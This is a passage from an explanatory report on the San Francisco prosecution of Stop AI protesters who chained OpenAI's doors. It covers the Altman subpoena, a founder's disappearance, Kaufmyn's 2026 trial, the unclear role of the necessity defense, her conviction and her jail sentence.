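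Kaufmyn also described the danger as much closer than Ellen had in October 2024. She told reporters that the defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". That estimate fitted the necessity defense better, but a California court that required anti-nuclear protesters to show an immediate threat would probably have found even one year too long.

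The defense wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness. On 3 November, a man walked on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena to testify. KQED describes the man as a member of the defense team, and WIRED reported Stop AI's claim that he was its public defender. In California, a defense lawyer can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge whether the testimony is relevant. The recipient can then ask a judge to cancel (quash) it, as Altman's lawyers did.

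Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify "that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman was unlikely to say that, but he had said that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us", a remark Kaufmyn later cited as one of her reasons for the blockade. Having him confirm that remark under oath could have helped the defendants show that their fear was reasonable, but it would have done little to show that they had no legal way to act on it.

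On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista ruled that the trial judge should decide whether Altman had to testify. Levy reported that the hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December. The court later moved the trial again, to 29 January 2026. Gazetteer SF reported that a judge quashed the subpoena in December, before any trial had begun, but it did not name the judge or give the judge's reasons. Kaufmyn said in June that her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena, but no source suggests that Altman ever testified.

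### The two founders

Kirchner did not appear at the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. Stop AI said it had expelled him earlier that week. The group alleged in a statement that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence. Kirchner announced that he no longer belonged to the group.

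Also on 21 November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Goldman writes that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". No source reports that prosecutors charged him over these allegations. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of "active threat activity".

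Stop AI members said they had been in contact with Kirchner on the evening of 20 November and found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty the next morning. He was still missing in April 2026. On 1 June, at her livestreamed press conference outside San Francisco's City Hall, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch.

Reichstadter did attend the November hearing, and told Levy he was willing to go to jail. After an earlier arrest, a judge had issued a stay-away order barring him from OpenAI's premises. He announced on X that he would keep protesting there, and police arrested him outside the headquarters two weeks after the hearing, on Thursday 4 December, the day before the trial was due to start. KQED found that he was still in the county jail the next day, held without bond.

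This was close to what Stop AI had planned in October 2024, when it said its members would return to the gate until a court held them. But Reichstadter was jailed for allegedly disobeying a judge, and a necessity defense to that charge would have had to justify the December protest separately. It is unclear how long he stayed in jail or what became of the new charge. He was free by 1 June 2026, when he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference. Gazetteer SF described him then as affiliated with Stop AI, although the group had said in April that it had removed him in 2025.

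### Kaufmyn's trial

No available report explains why the January trial date passed or why Kaufmyn eventually went to trial without the other two. Kirchner's absence accounts for only one of the two. Kaufmyn said the court gave her only a few days' notice to appear for the trial, which opened on 1 June 2026. That left little time to publicize it. About 20 supporters, most of them in red, came to the press conference that morning, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

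The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of all four misdemeanors:

| Charge | Penal Code section | What the law prohibits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing a business open to the public and refusing to leave when asked | Guilty, but the judge dismissed the charge |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to disrupt lawful business there | Guilty |
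| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with others to do something illegal, or to do something legal in a violent or disorderly way | Guilty |
| Refusing to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave | Guilty |

The District Attorney's office described the last offense as refusing to disperse at a riot, which makes the protest sound more violent than the evidence suggests. Section 409 also applies to peaceful gatherings that are unlawful for other reasons. The office's announcement also said that Kaufmyn had placed the chain, but KQED's reporter saw Reichstadter do it. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) gives a looser version of the prosecutors' claim, that she helped chain the entrance shut. None of the four charges required that she handle the chain herself.

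Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said without elaborating that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues". Section 602.1 exempts people engaged in activity that the state or federal constitution protects, so Begert may have concluded that the charge came too close to punishing protest. The other three convictions stood.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She did not say whom the protest had endangered. Chaining a door can be dangerous if people inside need to escape, but OpenAI's offices were closed, and the account from Jenkins's office doesn't mention anyone inside. The simpler argument against Kaufmyn was that she could have kept protesting legally a few feet away.

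Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury convicted her on every charge after hearing Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testify as an expert witness for the defense. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said. Russell has warned about the dangers of AI for years, but no detailed account of his testimony has appeared.

### Did the jury consider necessity?

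Mishaan planned to use a necessity defense, but Begert had apparently not decided whether to allow it when the trial opened. None of the reports on the verdict says whether Begert eventually instructed the jury on it.

Russell's testimony is some evidence that the judge allowed at least some argument about Kaufmyn's motives. An expert on AI risk has little to say about whether someone trespassed, so a judge who had ruled out all such argument would probably not have let Russell testify.

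Another possible explanation is the April 2026 ruling in the appeal of Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist. Under that ruling, evidence of an honest belief in necessity is relevant to trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, one of Kaufmyn's charges. Begert could therefore have let Russell testify about why Kaufmyn's fears were sincere without letting the jury acquit her on the ground of necessity.

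The Israeli news site ynet comes closest to answering the question. Its Hebrew article *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026) reports that the jury was not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. Taken literally, this means that jurors considered the defense and rejected it. But it could equally be a journalist's summary of a guilty verdict, written two months later and far from the courtroom.

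The length of the trial doesn't show whether the judge let the jury consider the necessity defense either. Kaufmyn had guessed that the trial would take ten days with that defense and fewer without it. It lasted seven working days, counting both the opening day and the day the verdict was announced. The jury probably heard at least some of the case against AI that Stop AI had wanted to present since 2024, but it is less certain that the judge allowed them to acquit Kaufmyn because of it.

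Even if he did, the verdict would not show that jurors thought AI was safe. They could have accepted everything Russell said and still convicted her because she had legal alternatives, or because locking an empty office would not have prevented the harm. Jurors in a criminal trial do not have to give their reasons.

### Two weeks in jail

On 22 June Kaufmyn announced that the court had sentenced her to 14 days in jail, about half of what she had expected. Mishaan said she would serve seven, because each day in jail counted as two. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. No source reports an appeal against the convictions.

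Kaufmyn, by then 69, began her sentence on Friday 14 August. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm" about AI. Ynet reports that she also argued she was not the one who should be there.

During her sentence she spoke by phone to Democracy Now!, which included the recording in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She said AI companies were racing to build systems that might kill everyone, and that their chief executives knew this and did not care. But she spent more of the short recording on harms she said were already happening, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. In October 2024, Ellen had wanted the legal defense to have a similar emphasis.

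Democracy Now! listed interfering with a business among the charges for which Kaufmyn was jailed, but if Mishaan was right, Begert had already dismissed that charge. Several outlets said Kaufmyn was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She may be the first person sentenced to jail for it, but Reichstadter had spent at least one night in the same jail the previous December after protesting at OpenAI.

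### The charges from 2024

Kaufmyn's conviction does not settle whether the October 2024 blockade was a crime. Stop AI did not name her in its trial notice as a defendant for any of the 2024 actions, and all the evidence the District Attorney's office described was from February 2025. The legal questions would also have differed, because two of her four charges depended on where she was sitting. Police had told her she was on private property, whereas the Florida Street gate may have opened onto a public sidewalk.

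Prosecutors may have merged the 2024 charges into the joint case. KQED wrote in December 2025 that the three defendants were awaiting trial over protests that began in 2024, and Reichstadter said Altman was subpoenaed because of blockades "from October to February". But Levy attributed the November hearing only to the arrests over the chained doors, and Reichstadter may have meant the whole campaign rather than just the protests before the court.

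It is also possible that prosecutors dropped the 2024 charges after January 2025. California generally does not allow prosecutors to refile a misdemeanor charge once a court has dismissed it, so a dismissal would have ended the case. If prosecutors kept the charges, the two founders probably agreed to some of the delay, because a misdemeanor defendant who is out of custody can normally insist on a trial within 45 days.

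The outcome of the founders' charges from February 2025 is just as uncertain. Kirchner's case could not go to trial while he was missing, and no source reports that police have found him or a judge has withdrawn the warrant. Reichstadter had not stood trial in San Francisco by late June 2026, but he may have made a plea deal, had his charges dismissed or still been waiting.
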